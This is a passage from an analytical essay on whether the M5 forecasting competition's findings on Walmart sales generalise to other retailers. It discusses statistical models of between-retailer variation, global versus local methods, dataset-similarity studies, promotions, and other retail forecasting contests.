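Rolling periods would settle large differences much sooner than small ones. Five periods were enough to put the winner's combination more than three standard errors ahead of bottom-up regression. The gap between the winner's combination and the middle-out model is much smaller and varies a lot from month to month. If its average and variability stayed the same, the gap would take about 26 periods, or two years, to reach two standard errors.

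Such a contest would also be harder to run. If it used past sales, the organisers would have to withhold a year or more of data and run the entrants' programs themselves, because entrants who received the sales month by month could go no faster than the releases. The winner's 220 models would need retraining for each period. A contest on live sales would not need withheld data, but teams would have to keep submitting for a year, and more than half of the M5's teams submitted nothing after the first three months.

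## Why thousands of series from one chain count as one case

Testing methods over a whole year would show which of them forecast Walmart's sales reliably. Another grocer would still have to decide whether those methods suit its own sales. The argument that leads from the M5 to that grocer has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Method A forecast more accurately than method B on the M5 data.
2. The grocer's data resemble the M5 data in whatever decides between A and B.
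3. So A will forecast more accurately than B for the grocer.

### What each step needs

Premise 1 needs a specific A and B, and a lead too large to be luck. The claim that the winning entry beat ES_bu on the M5 score meets these conditions, but the claim that machine learning beats statistics does not, because all four of the organisers' own machine-learning benchmarks lost to ES_bu. The M5 provides less support for the premise when A is meant to cover more methods.

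Premise 2 is harder to establish, because someone has to know which features of the data favour A over B and then compare the two datasets on those features. A foreign chain might sell different goods to different customers without any effect on which method forecasts better. A chain across the street from a Walmart might have the same weekly pattern and the same share of days without sales but set its prices only a day ahead, so a method that relies on future prices would lose part of its advantage. Theodorou and colleagues report only minor discrepancies between the M5 and two other grocers' data, but this supports premise 2 only if they measured the features that favour A over B.

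The conclusion also depends on the grocer running A and B as the M5 teams did. A company that copies the winner's code but skips the months of testing is using a different method from the A that was evaluated in M5.

Researchers still rely on this kind of inference. *Governance-aware autonomous retail coordination in artificial intelligence cities using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) tests a system of AI agents for retailers. It acknowledges that synthetic data alone cannot show that such a system works elsewhere. Its only outside check uses M5 data, limited to the 1,200 best-selling of the 30,490 product-store series. Real sales are a better check than simulated ones, but these all come from one chain and leave out its slower-selling products.

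### Separating Walmart from retailers in general

A simple statistical model shows what one retailer can and cannot reveal. Let $d_r$ be A's observed advantage over B at retailer $r$, in percentage points:

$$d_r=\mu+u_r+e_r$$

Here $\mu$ is A's average advantage over all retailers of the relevant kind, $u_r$ is the amount by which retailer $r$'s true advantage differs from that average, and $e_r$ is the sampling error from the particular products and weeks in the test. The M5 gives one value of $d_r$.

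Adding more Walmart products shrinks $e_r$, because good and bad luck on individual products averages out, but it doesn't change $u_r$, which all of Walmart's series share. It also doesn't help estimate how much retailers differ, just as measuring one person's height to the millimetre doesn't show how much heights vary. Comparing the ten stores shows how much A's advantage varies between Walmart stores, but not how much it varies between retailers, because the stores all belong to one company with one approach to pricing.

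Suppose A's observed advantage is 10 points with a sampling error of 1 (both figures are invented). A is then almost certainly the better method at Walmart. For a new retailer, the answer depends on $\tau$, the standard deviation of the true advantages across retailers. If all the variation is normal and every value of $\mu$ was equally plausible beforehand (a flat prior), then

$$P(\text{A is better at a new retailer})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{10}{\sqrt{2\tau^2+1}}\right)$$

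where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The $\tau^2$ counts twice because both Walmart and the new retailer may be unusual.

| Spread between retailers ($\tau$, points) | Chance that A is better at a new retailer |
|---|---|
| 2 | more than 99.9% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 20 | 64% |

The M5 data are equally compatible with every row. Adding more series would hardly help, because with $\tau$ at 10, removing all sampling error would raise the chance by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

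The same idea gives a rough exchange rate between series from one chain and series from many. If differences between retailers account for a share $\rho$ of the variation in A's advantage from series to series, and the series otherwise vary independently, then $n$ series from one retailer tell as much about $\mu$ as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

series that each come from a different retailer. With $\rho$ at just 1%, the M5's 30,490 product-store series are worth about 100. At 10% they are worth about 10, and as $\rho$ approaches 100% they are worth one.

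A sampling error of 1 point is also a low estimate. In Ma and Fildes's five test periods, the winner's lead over bottom-up regression varied from month to month with a standard deviation of about 9.5 points. Adding products doesn't average out this variation, because they are all measured over the same month. With an error of 9.5 points, the chance in the table's first row drops to 84%.

A single sample of pure copper is enough to establish copper's melting point, because chemists have good reason to think that all pure copper melts at the same temperature. In the model's terms, they know that $\tau$ is close to zero. The organisers compare forecasting competitions with experiments in the hard sciences, but that comparison requires a similar reason to think that $\tau$ is close to zero for retailers.

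Alroomi and colleagues point out that every forecasting competition has had a different winner, and ask whether anyone should expect a method to win twice. This is a good reason not to count on the exact winning method elsewhere. It is weaker evidence against relying on whole families of methods, since new methods and entrants appear each time, and global methods won both the M4 and the M5.

### Features that could reverse a ranking

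Understanding the data-generating process would give better grounds for generalising. This is the mechanism that produces a series, including its trend, seasonality, randomness, links to other series and response to prices and events. Nobody can describe it in full for a shop, and Hyndman argues in *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions* that real data come from processes far more complicated than any model. But researchers can identify features that favour one method over another.

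Seasonality and intermittency reverse the ranking of two methods within the M5 itself. Makridakis and colleagues found the seasonal naive forecast 38% more accurate than Croston's method for total sales but 27% less accurate for single products in single stores, over the same shops and the same four weeks. The seasonal naive forecast repeats last week's sales, which captures the weekly cycle in the totals, but a single product's sales in one week are mostly chance. A company that sells a few popular items every day could therefore need a different method from one that stocks thousands of slow sellers.

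**Advance knowledge of prices and events** matters in a similar way. Adding events and SNAP days to top-down exponential smoothing cut the error by 25.5% for total sales and by 2.7% for departments in stores, but raised it by 0.2% for single products in single stores. A grocer outside the US has no SNAP days, and a chain that decides its promotions at the last minute can't use them in a four-week forecast. But a chain that plans heavy promotions ahead might gain more from price data than Walmart does, so the winner's advantage could also be larger at other chains.

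Length of history differs greatly between datasets. The median M5 product-store series has 1,782 daily values. *Forecasting intermittent and sparse time series* describes three collections of spare-parts demand with 24, 51 and 84 monthly values per series. A local method has only those few values to work with for each part. Short series also limit flexible methods that can't pool data across series. Hyndman attributes the poor record of neural networks in early competitions to short series, the longest of which had 126 observations.

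The M5's series are more closely related than the M4's. The M4's series ranged from hourly to yearly and mostly did not line up in time, though a global model could still learn general patterns from them, such as how quickly trends tend to fade. The M5's series all share one calendar, and Makridakis and colleagues write that this made cross-learning much easier to apply than in the M4. Other retailers' data have the same structure, which supports applying the M5 result to them, but a collection of unrelated economic indicators lacks it.

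Machine learning can do well on noisy, high-frequency data, even though noise might be expected to favour simple methods. *Selected Topics in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) cites Fry and Brundage, who wrote about forecasting at Google and reported that machine learning did increasingly well on web data that were noisier than the M4's and recorded at much shorter intervals. Nearly half of the M4's series were monthly and only 4% daily.

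### When one model for all series should win

The leading M5 entries were global and ES_bu was local, so a retailer would like to know when global methods beat local ones. *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* (Montero-Manso and Hyndman, 2020) shows that the series don't have to be similar. It proves that for any set of local forecasts, a single function exists that produces all of them. The function takes a series' whole history as input, so it can treat every history differently. If two series have identical histories, a local method would give them the same forecast anyway.

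The proof fails if the function uses only recent data, because two products can have the same sales over the last four weeks but different sales before that. Global models may therefore need more past data as input than local ones.

That a suitable function exists does not mean that training will find it. Montero-Manso and Hyndman's second result concerns overfitting, the gap between a method's error on past data and its error on new data. Suppose there are $K$ series, each with the equivalent of $N$ independent observations. A local method picks one of $h$ candidate models for each series, and a global method picks one of $J$ candidates for the whole set. If the series are independent and errors are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the gap is smaller than

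$$\text{local: }\sqrt{\frac{K\log h+\log(2/\delta)}{2NK}}\qquad\qquad\text{global: }\sqrt{\frac{\log J+\log(2/\delta)}{2NK}}$$

In the local formula, $K$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator and almost cancels, so adding series barely reduces the risk of overfitting. In the global formula, $K$ appears only in the denominator, so the risk falls as series are added. The two limits are equal when $J=h^K$. With 100 series and three candidate models for each, that happens when the global method can choose among $3^{100}$ models, a number with 48 digits. This helps explain how a pooled model with thousands of settings can overfit less than thousands of small models.

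These are worst-case limits, so a lower limit doesn't guarantee a lower error. The local method has the better limit for one series considered alone. The M5's series are also correlated, so they hold less information than the same number of independent series would. The result applies to future values of the series in the set, not to series from another company.

In Montero-Manso and Hyndman's experiments, global methods usually did better than local ones, but there were exceptions. On the M3's monthly series, a pooled linear regression did worse than the local methods when the shortest series limited how many past values it could use, but better when they tested it on longer series and let it use more past values. When they pooled the entire M4 and used only the last 12 values of each series, both a linear model and a neural network did worse than the local methods. The network did better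 than the local methods once it also received each series' frequency and other descriptive features.

In *Global Models for Time Series Forecasting*, Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara (2020) simulated data from known formulas, which let them control the data-generating process. For each scenario, they created 100 or 1,000 datasets and compared local regressions, a pooled regression and pooled machine-learning models. The table shows percentage errors (sMAPE) for some of their results. Only figures in the same row are comparable.

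| Simulated series | Local regressions | Pooled regression | Pooled LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, same pattern, 18 values each | 19.5 | **17.7** | 19.3 |
| Linear, same pattern, 180 values each | 21.2 | **21.1** | 21.7 |
| Linear, a different pattern in each | **20.0** | 21.7 | 21.9 |
| Chaotic, same pattern | 8.0 | 7.8 | **0.5** |
| Chaotic, a different pattern in each | 10.9 | 12.0 | **9.6** |

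Each of the three methods performs best under some conditions. Pooling helps most when series are short and alike. The local regressions perform nearly as well with ten times as much history, and they perform best when every series follows its own linear pattern. LightGBM is best when the pattern is non-linear, meaning that the effect of past values is not proportional to their size.

The linear rows favour regression because it is the correct model for those data. A retailer never knows the correct model, and Hewamalage and colleagues recommend methods like LightGBM for that situation. The chaotic rows exaggerate LightGBM's strength, since no shop's sales are predictable to within half a percent. None of the simulations includes prices or events. They show that rankings can flip when the process generating the data changes, but not how much real retailers' processes differ.

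### What the organisers claim

The organisers accept much of this criticism. Makridakis and colleagues write that findings from a dataset like the M5 "cannot be generalized beyond the specific area covered by the data", except for general conclusions about methods and how forecasters choose and evaluate them. They also call for tests outside hierarchical retail sales. But in their conclusions they write, without this limit, that the M5 "proved the superiority of ML methods".

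The concession also leaves the "area" undefined. If it means retail sales, the M5's results can be applied to retailers other than Walmart without further argument. Two of the three organisers, Makridakis and Spiliotis, took a narrower view a year later in *The future of forecasting competitions*, written with Chris Fry and Fotios Petropoulos. They wrote that the results would not necessarily apply to a Chinese grocer in the same year, another American grocer in 2021, fashion and pharmacy chains, online shops, or firms with different promotions. Their view is more defensible because the M5 covers only one retailer.

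The organisers argue that a focused dataset serves its own field better than a mixed one, because even 100,000 varied series can differ on average from the data in a particular application. This is persuasive for a grocer. The M4 had no intermittent series, no prices and few daily records, so it held almost nothing like the sales of one product in one shop. In the model above, a mixed competition estimates an average over many fields, and an average that includes birth rates and share prices may be a worse guide to a supermarket than data from one other supermarket.

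Mixed data can also be unrepresentative. Spiliotis, Kouloumos and colleagues (2020), in *Are forecasting competitions data representative of the reality*, compared older benchmark datasets with the M4 and concluded that many of them may deviate from reality. This comparison assumes that the M4 represents the real world.

Hyndman (2020), in *A brief history of forecasting competitions*, asked organisers to define the population their data come from and to state how far their findings extend. The M5 only partly meets this request. Its organisers named a field, the daily sales of retail companies, but they used the retailer that provided data rather than sampling companies from that field.

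### Competitions with more than one case

*The future of forecasting competitions* sorts contests into generic ones such as the M4, specific ones such as the M5, and semi-specific ones, which stay within one field but cover several applications. A 2014 energy contest, for instance, asked for forecasts of electricity demand, prices, wind power and solar power. The paper also proposes an "athlon", a set of separate challenges with a winner for each and an overall winner. One challenge might use intermittent series and another might supply prices and promotions, which would show the conditions under which a method stops outperforming others.

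Another proposal is to hold competitions on synthetic data, where the organisers know the trend, the noise and any sudden changes. Like the simulations above, such competitions could show which conditions reverse a ranking of methods. Organisers would still need real data to learn which conditions retailers face.

A semi-specific retail contest would address the gap in the M5 most directly. Suppose the organisers had kept the total number of series the same but taken about 1,500 from each of 20 chains, and had found the same average advantage of 10 points. If sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of series, the error at each chain would be about 4.5 points instead of 1. The chance that A is better at a new retailer would still rise from 76% to 83%, assuming a true spread of 10 points between retailers.

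The larger benefit is that researchers could estimate the spread instead of guessing it. The observed advantages would have a standard deviation of about 5 points if $\tau$ were 2 and about 11 if it were 10, and 20 chains are enough to tell these apart.

Such a contest needs 20 companies willing to share their sales records. *The future of forecasting competitions* also suggests code-only contests, in which teams submit programs and the organisers run them on several test periods. This could work across companies if each chain ran the programs on its own computers and released only the scores.

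## Whether Walmart's sales resemble those of other retailers

Researchers can examine premise 2, that another grocer's data resemble the M5's, without running a contest across many chains. They need only compare past sales from a few companies. Theodorou and colleagues compared the M5 series with those of two other grocers and concluded that the differences were small. Their study, three of whose six authors had organised the M5, is the main defence of applying the competition's results to other retailers.

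### The three retailers

Theodorou and colleagues looked for companies whose regions, goods and marketing differed from Walmart's. They ruled out most datasets from earlier Kaggle contests because these covered other industries, recorded sales at other intervals, or came from Walmart. That left Corporación Favorita, a South American grocer whose data come from Ecuador. The second dataset came from a large Greek supermarket chain, which they do not name.

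| | M5 (Walmart) | Corporación Favorita | Greek chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2011 – April 2016 | January 2013 – August 2017 | April 2018 – May 2020 |
| Stores | 10 | 54 | 227 |
| Series | 30,490 | 174,654 | 7,248 |
| Average length (days) | 1,507 | 1,114 | 748 |
| Smooth (short gaps, steady amounts) | 6.8% | 23.1% | 10.6% |
| Erratic (short gaps, uneven amounts) | 2.9% | 20.7% | 18.1% |
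| Intermittent (long gaps, steady amounts) | 73.4% | 25.4% | 29.6% |
| Lumpy (long gaps, uneven amounts) | 17.0% | 30.9% | 41.8% |

The Greek series are not quite comparable with the others, because each covers a warehouse instead of a single shop. Combining the sales of several shops leaves fewer days without sales. If each of ten shops sells a product on one day in seven, and the shops' sales are unrelated, at least one of them sells it on about four days in five.

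### From 2,508 features to a map

To compare so many series, Theodorou and colleagues described each one by its features, which here are numbers that summarise a whole series, such as the percentage of days without sales. They narrowed these down and drew a map in five steps:

1. They calculated 836 features of each series' daily sales, then repeated the calculation for weekly and monthly sales, because a slow seller's trend or season may show up only over longer intervals. This gave 2,508 features, of which 1,654 were usable.
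2. They dropped 132 features that did not differ significantly between the M5's own states, stores, categories or departments.
3. They scored the rest by how well they told apart series with different forecasts, grouped features that performed alike, and kept the best in each group. That left 42.
4. A technique called t-SNE turned each series' 42 numbers into a point on a flat map, with similar series close together.
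5. They laid a grid of 30 by 30 squares over the map, which gave 900 cells.

They then measured overlap in two ways. Miscoverage is the share of the 900 cells that contain at least one series from one retailer but none from a second. The non-overlapping ratio is the share of the first retailer's series that lie in those cells.

| Series from | Missing from the cell | Share of the 900 cells | Share of the retailer's series |
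|---|---|---|---|
| Favorita | M5 | 5.56% | 2.48% |
| Greek chain | M5 | 0.67% | 0.37% |
| M5 | Favorita | 0.11% | 0.02% |
| M5 | Greek chain | 18.78% | 14.70% |
| Favorita | Greek chain | 23.56% | 24.23% |
| Greek chain | Favorita | 0% | 0% |

About 97.5% of Favorita's series and 99.6% of the Greek chain's fall in cells that also contain Walmart series. Theodorou and colleagues conclude that the M5's findings can be relevant to various retailers.

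They also tried a simpler set of eight features, including the average gap between sales and the strength of the trend, each at the three time scales. They compared the resulting maps by eye and again saw only small differences.

### What it takes to cover a cell

Theodorou and colleagues explicitly assume that a single M5 series is enough to count a cell as covered. This assumption is lenient for a dataset as large as the M5's. If only one Walmart series in 10,000 followed some unusual pattern, a random sample of 30,490 series, the size of the M5 dataset, would still have a 95% chance of including at least one such series. A sample of 7,248, the size of the Greek dataset, would have a 52% chance.

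Size therefore explains part of the table. Favorita has the most series and covers nearly every cell that the others occupy, while the Greek chain has the fewest and leaves the most cells empty. Theodorou and colleagues accept that size matters to some extent, but point out that the M5 covers Favorita well with less than a fifth as many series. That is a fair answer to the objection that ten stores are too few to contain much variety, but it doesn't address how common each pattern is.

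The class shares give a rough measure of how similar two retailers' sales are. Adding up the smaller of the two retailers' shares in each of the four classes gives their overlap, which is 100% for identical mixes. The overlap is 85% between Favorita and the Greek chain, 56% between the M5 and the Greek chain, and 52% between the M5 and Favorita. By this measure, the two grocers are much more like each other than either is like Walmart.

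The mix of series classes alone can reverse a ranking of methods. In an invented example, method A has an average error of 0.90 on intermittent series and 1.00 on all others, while method B has an average error of 0.95 on every class. These errors are the same at all three retailers, and every series counts equally.

| Retailer | Intermittent series | Error of method A | Error of method B |
|---|---|---|---|
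| M5 (Walmart) | 73.4% | **0.927** | 0.950 |
| Greek chain | 29.6% | 0.970 | **0.950** |
| Favorita | 25.4% | 0.975 | **0.950** |

In this example, Method A wins wherever more than half of the series are intermittent. The M5 contains all four classes, so it fully covers Favorita's series, but a manager at Favorita who adopted the M5's winner would have picked the worse method.

Coverage is more useful if forecasters do as Theodorou and colleagues suggest, which is to find the M5 series that resemble their own and choose the methods that did best on those. A grocer could, for instance, calculate each method's M5 error for each class of series, then weight each class by its share of the grocer's own series. Even the M5's rarest class, the erratic series, contains about 880 series, each for one product in one store. In the example, this weighting would correctly lead Favorita to method B. For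 real methods, it works only if they do equally well on similar-looking series at both companies. Theodorou and colleagues compared sales patterns at the three retailers but did not test whether the same methods forecast best at all three.

### How much the features capture

Some of the 42 features are also poor guides to forecasting. The published list includes 24 Fourier coefficients, which describe a series as a sum of waves. Each coefficient is numbered by how many complete waves fit into the series, so the same coefficient describes a longer cycle in a longer series. The 63rd daily coefficient describes a cycle of about 24 days in an M5 series of average length and about 12 days in a Greek one.

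Twelve of the 24 features measure only the angle of a wave (where its peaks fall). If a product has no real cycle of the wave's length, the angle is more or less random, and random angles cover the same range at every retailer. This probably makes the three datasets look more alike than they are. The simpler analysis avoids the problem, but Theodorou and colleagues report no overlap figures for it.

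The comparison also covers only the most detailed series. The M5 winner's large gains over ES_bu came on totals, so whether the method would do as well for the other chains depends on how their totals behave. Theodorou and colleagues describe some differences. Favorita's total sales are more volatile than Walmart's or the Greek chain's, and the Greek chain's show less of a trend. Most of the Greek chain's stores close on most Sundays, whereas Walmart and Favorita close only at Christmas.

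Theodorou and colleagues add that the period the data came from made no difference to coverage, even though the Greek data include the first wave of COVID-19. But the pandemic takes up only the last few months of a two-year record, and most of the features summarise the whole series, so even a large disruption would have had a limited effect on them.

Fildes, Kolassa and Ma (2022), in *Post-script*, describe how severely the Covid-19 pandemic disrupted retailers. Customers made fewer trips and bought more on each, which made demand lumpier, and panic buying emptied the shelves of some products. Even sales of jigsaw puzzles and cat litter boxes broke with their previous patterns. Fildes and colleagues advise forecasters to mark zero sales during closures and shortages as invalid, and to separate temporary surges from lasting changes in habits. The M5 data end in June 2016, so the competition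 did not test how well methods handle such disruption.

### Everyday low prices

Kolassa argues that most retailers rely on promotions, while Walmart runs few and keeps its prices low every day, and that this strategy made the M5 unusually easy for exponential smoothing.

A simple case shows why. A shop sells 10 bottles of olive oil a day at full price and 30 a day during a week-long offer. Simple exponential smoothing with $a=0.2$ starts the offer with a forecast of 10. After seven days the forecast has risen to

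$$30-20\times0.8^{7}\approx 25.8$$

If the shop forecasts the next 28 days that evening, the method predicts 25.8 bottles a day, although sales are about to fall back to 10. A model given the dates of the offers can learn both figures. Makridakis and colleagues warn that events and promotions can distort the pattern a method learns from past sales unless forecasters remove their effects first.

Promotions can be hard to model from prices alone. Kolassa shows daily sales of olive oil and bottled water at a European store, where offers varied widely in length and effect. The best-selling offers on water were not the ones with the largest price cuts, so a price column like the M5's would not have captured much of what affected sales. Promotions also change how much demand varies, and therefore how much safety stock a shop needs.

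If Kolassa is right, the M5 probably understates how much machine learning could gain at other chains. Exponential smoothing would do worse there, and methods that can use a promotion calendar would have more information to learn from. More teams might beat ES_bu. Kolassa hopes that future retail contests will include promotional data, on which complex methods should beat exponential smoothing more clearly.

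The larger gain is likely but not certain. A boosted-tree model has little relevant data to learn from when a chain tries an offer unlike any before. A regression with promotion data may also be harder to beat than exponential smoothing without it. Fildes and colleagues describe a test on weekly sales from the market-research firm IRI, which contain more promotions than Walmart's. Global machine learning did better on average than regressions and time-series models. Exponential smoothing did worst on average but was the best method on more individual series than any other.

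Theodorou and colleagues partly answer Kolassa's objection, because both of the chains they compare with Walmart use promotions and discounts to drive sales. Few of these chains' sales histories were unlike anything at Walmart, so promotions do not seem to create wholly new patterns, though they may well make some patterns more common. Erratic and lumpy series, the two types with uneven amounts, together make up 20% of the M5 data, 52% of Favorita's and 60% of the Greek chain's. Promotions would produce this kind of unevenness, but differences in products and the Greek chain's warehouse-level data could also contribute.

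Products with similar sales histories can also differ greatly in how much a forecaster knows about their future sales. Suppose two products at different chains each sell 10 units on most days and 30 on one day in ten. At one chain, the busy days are promotions that the forecaster can see in a calendar, and at the other they occur by chance. The two sales histories would have much the same features, but a model that uses the calendar could forecast the promoted product far better than exponential smoothing could. It would have no such advantage for the other product.

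Theodorou and colleagues acknowledge that they ignored this kind of information. They also note that other retailers may have data that the M5 lacked, such as weather forecasts, product reviews and fuel prices. Their study therefore does not refute Kolassa's main point, since the value of promotion data depends on what forecasters know in advance.

### What Walmart's own forecasters say

In *Applicability of the M5 to Forecasting at Walmart*, Walmart forecasters Seaman and Bowman (2022) consider the M5 unique among forecasting competitions because it closely parallels the challenges of forecasting in industry. Their view is compatible with Kolassa's, because a contest can realistically include thousands of related products and many days without sales, yet contain few promotions. But even if the task was realistic for Walmart, a different method might win at a chain with other goods and prices.

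Retailers also use forecasts of the same sales for different purposes. Seaman (2018), in *Considerations of a retail forecasting practitioner*, compares item-level forecasts for setting prices with those for managing stock. The two uses lead to different objectives, error measures, and trade-offs between accuracy and speed. The M5's score therefore may not identify the best method for every department of one retailer, let alone for every retailer.

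The ten stores in the M5 data also do not represent all of Walmart's business. *Enabling SAS® Forecast Server To Perform Best On Automated walmart.com Sales Forecasting* (Chobanyan and Fatnani, 2019) reports that the company's online sales follow a very different pattern between Thanksgiving and Christmas than during the rest of the year. The patterns also differ between home delivery and store pick-up, and between departments such as electronics and pharmacy.

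Walmart's store sales can also look different depending on how finely they are recorded. According to *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (2020), about 16% of the series in an earlier contest on Walmart store sales were intermittent. That contest used weekly data, whereas the M5's much higher share comes from daily sales of single products. A comparison between Walmart and another chain therefore needs data at the same level of detail before any difference can be attributed to the company.

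### Fresh food, fashion and online shops

Theodorou and colleagues limit their conclusions to physical stores, mainly grocers. They think online retailers and sellers of goods such as medicines and electronics may have different sales patterns. Later research describes differences in the data and in what these retailers need from a forecast.

**Fresh food** often sells out, which makes sales a poor measure of demand. *FreshRetailNet-50K* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) contains hourly sales of 863 perishable products from Dingdong, a Chinese online grocer that delivers within 30 minutes from small local warehouses. The data cover 898 of these warehouses from March to June 2024 and mark every hour in which a product was out of stock. After restocking at 6 a.m., less than 2% of products were usually out of stock, but by 8 p.m. 26% were.

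If a shop runs out of strawberries at 11 a.m. after selling 100 boxes, the record shows sales of 100 even if customers wanted 200. A method trained on that record forecasts too little demand, so the shop orders too little and runs out again. When Wang and colleagues estimated the missing demand before forecasting, the average underestimate fell from 7.37% to almost zero. Promotions raised sales by a median of 43%, and shortages were more common with deeper discounts, so the records probably understate how much demand the discounts created.

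The M5 data has no stock records, so nobody can apply the same correction to it. A fresh-food retailer that needs to know demand could therefore rank the methods differently.

Price cuts on food near its expiry date can cause the opposite error. Some customers buy a yoghurt only because it is marked down. If the shop counts all such sales as normal demand, it will order too much and have more to mark down later. *Discounted Sales of Expiring Perishables* (2026) describes a large European grocer that counts a fixed share of discounted sales as demand, although the true share probably varies between products and stores. Two grocers with the same sales records could need different forecasts, depending on how many of their sales came from markdowns.

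Online fashion is even less like the M5, because the retailer uses forecasts to set its prices. Zalando, which sells in 25 European markets, trains one model on all its products and predicts weekly demand 26 weeks ahead. *Deep Learning based Forecasting* (2023) explains that Zalando needs a forecast for each of several possible discounts. *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (2026) reports that it changes more prices and offers a wider range of discounts than usual during sales events. This is nearly the reverse of Walmart's everyday low pricing.

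The M5 gave entrants the actual future prices, so it did not test whether a model could predict sales at prices Walmart never charged. Suppose a fashion retailer marks down only the coats that sell badly, so low prices go with low sales in its records. A model that learns this pattern can forecast well, and could win a contest like the M5, as long as the retailer keeps choosing markdowns this way. But the model may wrongly predict that a deeper discount would reduce sales, which would make it a bad guide to setting prices.

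Online grocers also can lose more when they run out of stock, because a customer who finds one item missing may abandon the whole basket. *Dynamic Stochastic Inventory Management in E-Grocery Retailing* (2022) gives typical service targets of 97% to 99%. The M5's uncertainty track, which scored forecasts of the 97.5% and 99.5% quantiles, is therefore more relevant to these companies than the accuracy track.

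Fildes and colleagues add that online retailers can adjust prices for individual customers and see what people browse before they buy. This information should improve forecasts, although evidence that online search data in particular help remains weak. Online retailers also introduce new products quickly, so pooling may help them more than it did with the M5's long sales histories.

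## What happened on other retailers' data and in other fields

Similar sales patterns are only indirect evidence that a method will work at another company. The direct test is to run boosted trees, neural networks and simpler methods on that company's own data and compare their errors. Kaggle had hosted several contests that did this before the M5 began, and researchers have since run more controlled comparisons.

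### Six contests before the M5

In *Kaggle forecasting competitions*, Bojer and Meldgaard review six contests on daily or weekly data.

| Contest | What entrants forecast | Error measure | Winner's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart store sales, 2014 | Weekly sales of 3,331 store-departments, up to 39 weeks ahead | Weighted absolute error | Exponential smoothing and other statistical methods |
| Walmart in stormy weather, 2015 | Daily sales in 255 product-store series, on the days around storms | Squared error of logarithms | Two kinds of regression |
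| Rossmann, 2015 | Daily sales of 1,115 drugstores, up to 48 days ahead | Squared percentage error | XGBoost (boosted trees) |
| Wikipedia, 2017 | Daily views of about 145,000 pages, 12 to 42 days ahead | sMAPE | Neural networks |
| Favorita, 2018 | Daily sales in about 210,000 product-store series, up to 16 days ahead | Weighted squared error of logarithms | LightGBM and neural networks |
| Recruit restaurants, 2018 | Daily visitors to 821 restaurants, up to 39 days ahead | Squared error of logarithms | LightGBM, XGBoost and neural networks |

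The 2014 contest also used Walmart's sales, but statistical methods won, which does not fit the M5's conclusions well. The winner estimated the seasonal and holiday patterns shared by series in the same department, used them to remove noise from each series, and then applied a mixture of standard methods to each series separately. One exponential smoothing model from this mixture would have won on its own. The third-placed entrant averaged the two closest weeks of the previous year, adjusted for growth and warm days, and finished only 4% behind the winner.

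Boosted trees may have lost in 2014 because the tools were immature. XGBoost came out only after that contest, and nobody had yet adapted it to time series when the stormy-weather contest began. Bojer and Meldgaard think the data mattered too. The 2014 series were weekly department totals with few gaps, and the extra data on fuel prices, unemployment and markdowns added little. The M5 winner beat ES_bu by 21% on the daily sales of departments in stores, the closest match to the 2014 task. Trees can now do well on department sales, at least when forecasting four weeks ahead, which is a hint that the immature tools mattered more than the data.

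Bojer and Meldgaard compared the six winners only with the naive and seasonal naive forecasts, because exponential smoothing cannot handle the gaps in these data unless someone fills them first. The winners' lead over exponential smoothing is therefore unknown. The better of the two naive forecasts had an error 36% to 42% higher than the winner's in four contests, and more than twice as high in the Rossmann and Favorita contests.

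In the Rossmann contest, the best entry built on the statistical methods ARIMA and exponential smoothing came 26th. It also used XGBoost to correct its errors, but the winner still beat it by 11%. Entries using Kalman filters, a statistical method that updates an estimate of a series' level with each new value, did better. One came eighth in the Wikipedia contest, about 6% behind the winner, and another finished 2.4% behind the winner in the restaurant contest.

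All six winners combined several models and trained on many series at once, although some also used models fitted to individual series. Promotions, holidays and restaurant reservations improved forecasts in most of the contests that supplied them. Weather and economic data helped little, even though entrants received the actual future values, which a shop would not have when forecasting. Many of the top 25 entrants in each contest never described their methods, which weakens this evidence.

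Bojer and Meldgaard used these contests to make nine predictions about the M5, in a manuscript dated two weeks before it closed. Six of the predictions are easy to check.

| Prediction | Outcome in the M5 |
|---|---|
| The winner will pool series, and global or hybrid models will dominate | Correct |
| Boosted trees and neural networks will both beat established benchmarks | Correct for the leading entries |
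| Combinations will take the top places, probably mixing trees and networks | Partly correct: the top three averaged models, but only the runner-up used both kinds |
| Leading entrants will validate on held-out periods | Correct for the top four |
| Known prices, promotions and events will improve accuracy | Correct for events, mainly on totals; the organisers did not test prices separately |
| Entrants will find new ways to exploit the hierarchy | Mostly wrong: the winner simply added up product forecasts |

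These predictions are broad, and anyone who followed Kaggle could have made several of them. They are still better evidence than similarities noticed afterwards, because Bojer and Meldgaard made them before they knew the ranking. From the data of a grocer in Ecuador, a drugstore chain and a group of restaurants, they had worked out roughly what kind of method would win at Walmart. A retailer who uses the M5 for guidance makes the reverse inference, from Walmart's data to its own.

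### Newer tests on shop sales

In *Comparative Analysis of Modern Machine Learning Models for Retail Sales Forecasting*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2025) used daily sales of hygiene products from a large retailer in south-east Europe. About 70% of the series were intermittent and 23% lumpy, a mix close to the M5's, but the retailer plans annually and needed forecasts 365 days ahead. The table shows the average RMSSE over a single test period, first with a separate model for each group of products and then with one model for the whole category.

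| Method | One model per product group | One model for the category |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.758 | 0.773 |
| XGBoost | 0.759 | 0.784 |
| N-HiTS (neural network) | 0.930 | 1.463 |
| N-BEATS (neural network) | 0.951 | 1.482 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer (neural network) | 0.952 | 1.319 |

Trees were clearly more accurate, but the comparison was not quite even. The software for the networks required at least 730 days of history, and only 6,966 of some 70,000 series had that much. When Hobor and colleagues filled the gaps with estimated values, nearly all the series qualified and N-HiTS improved to 0.876, still well behind the trees' best results. Filling the gaps made LightGBM much worse. These results support the M5's ranking of trees above networks, but they don't include exponential smoothing.

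*Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain* (Iyer and Dabbeeru, 2026) compares LightGBM with a neural network on data from several retailers. They tuned both models with the same search procedure, then scored them on later periods that the search had not used. The network is a "world model" that keeps a running summary of each product's state and moves it forward one day or week at a time, using the planned prices and promotions. The datasets are the M5, Favorita, 55 breakfast products from 77 American stores ("Breakfast at the Frat"), and six product categories from Dominick's, a Chicago grocery chain, in the 1990s. The scores are WRMSSE, averaged over the hierarchy levels of each dataset.

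| Data | Test periods | LightGBM | World model | Average of the two |
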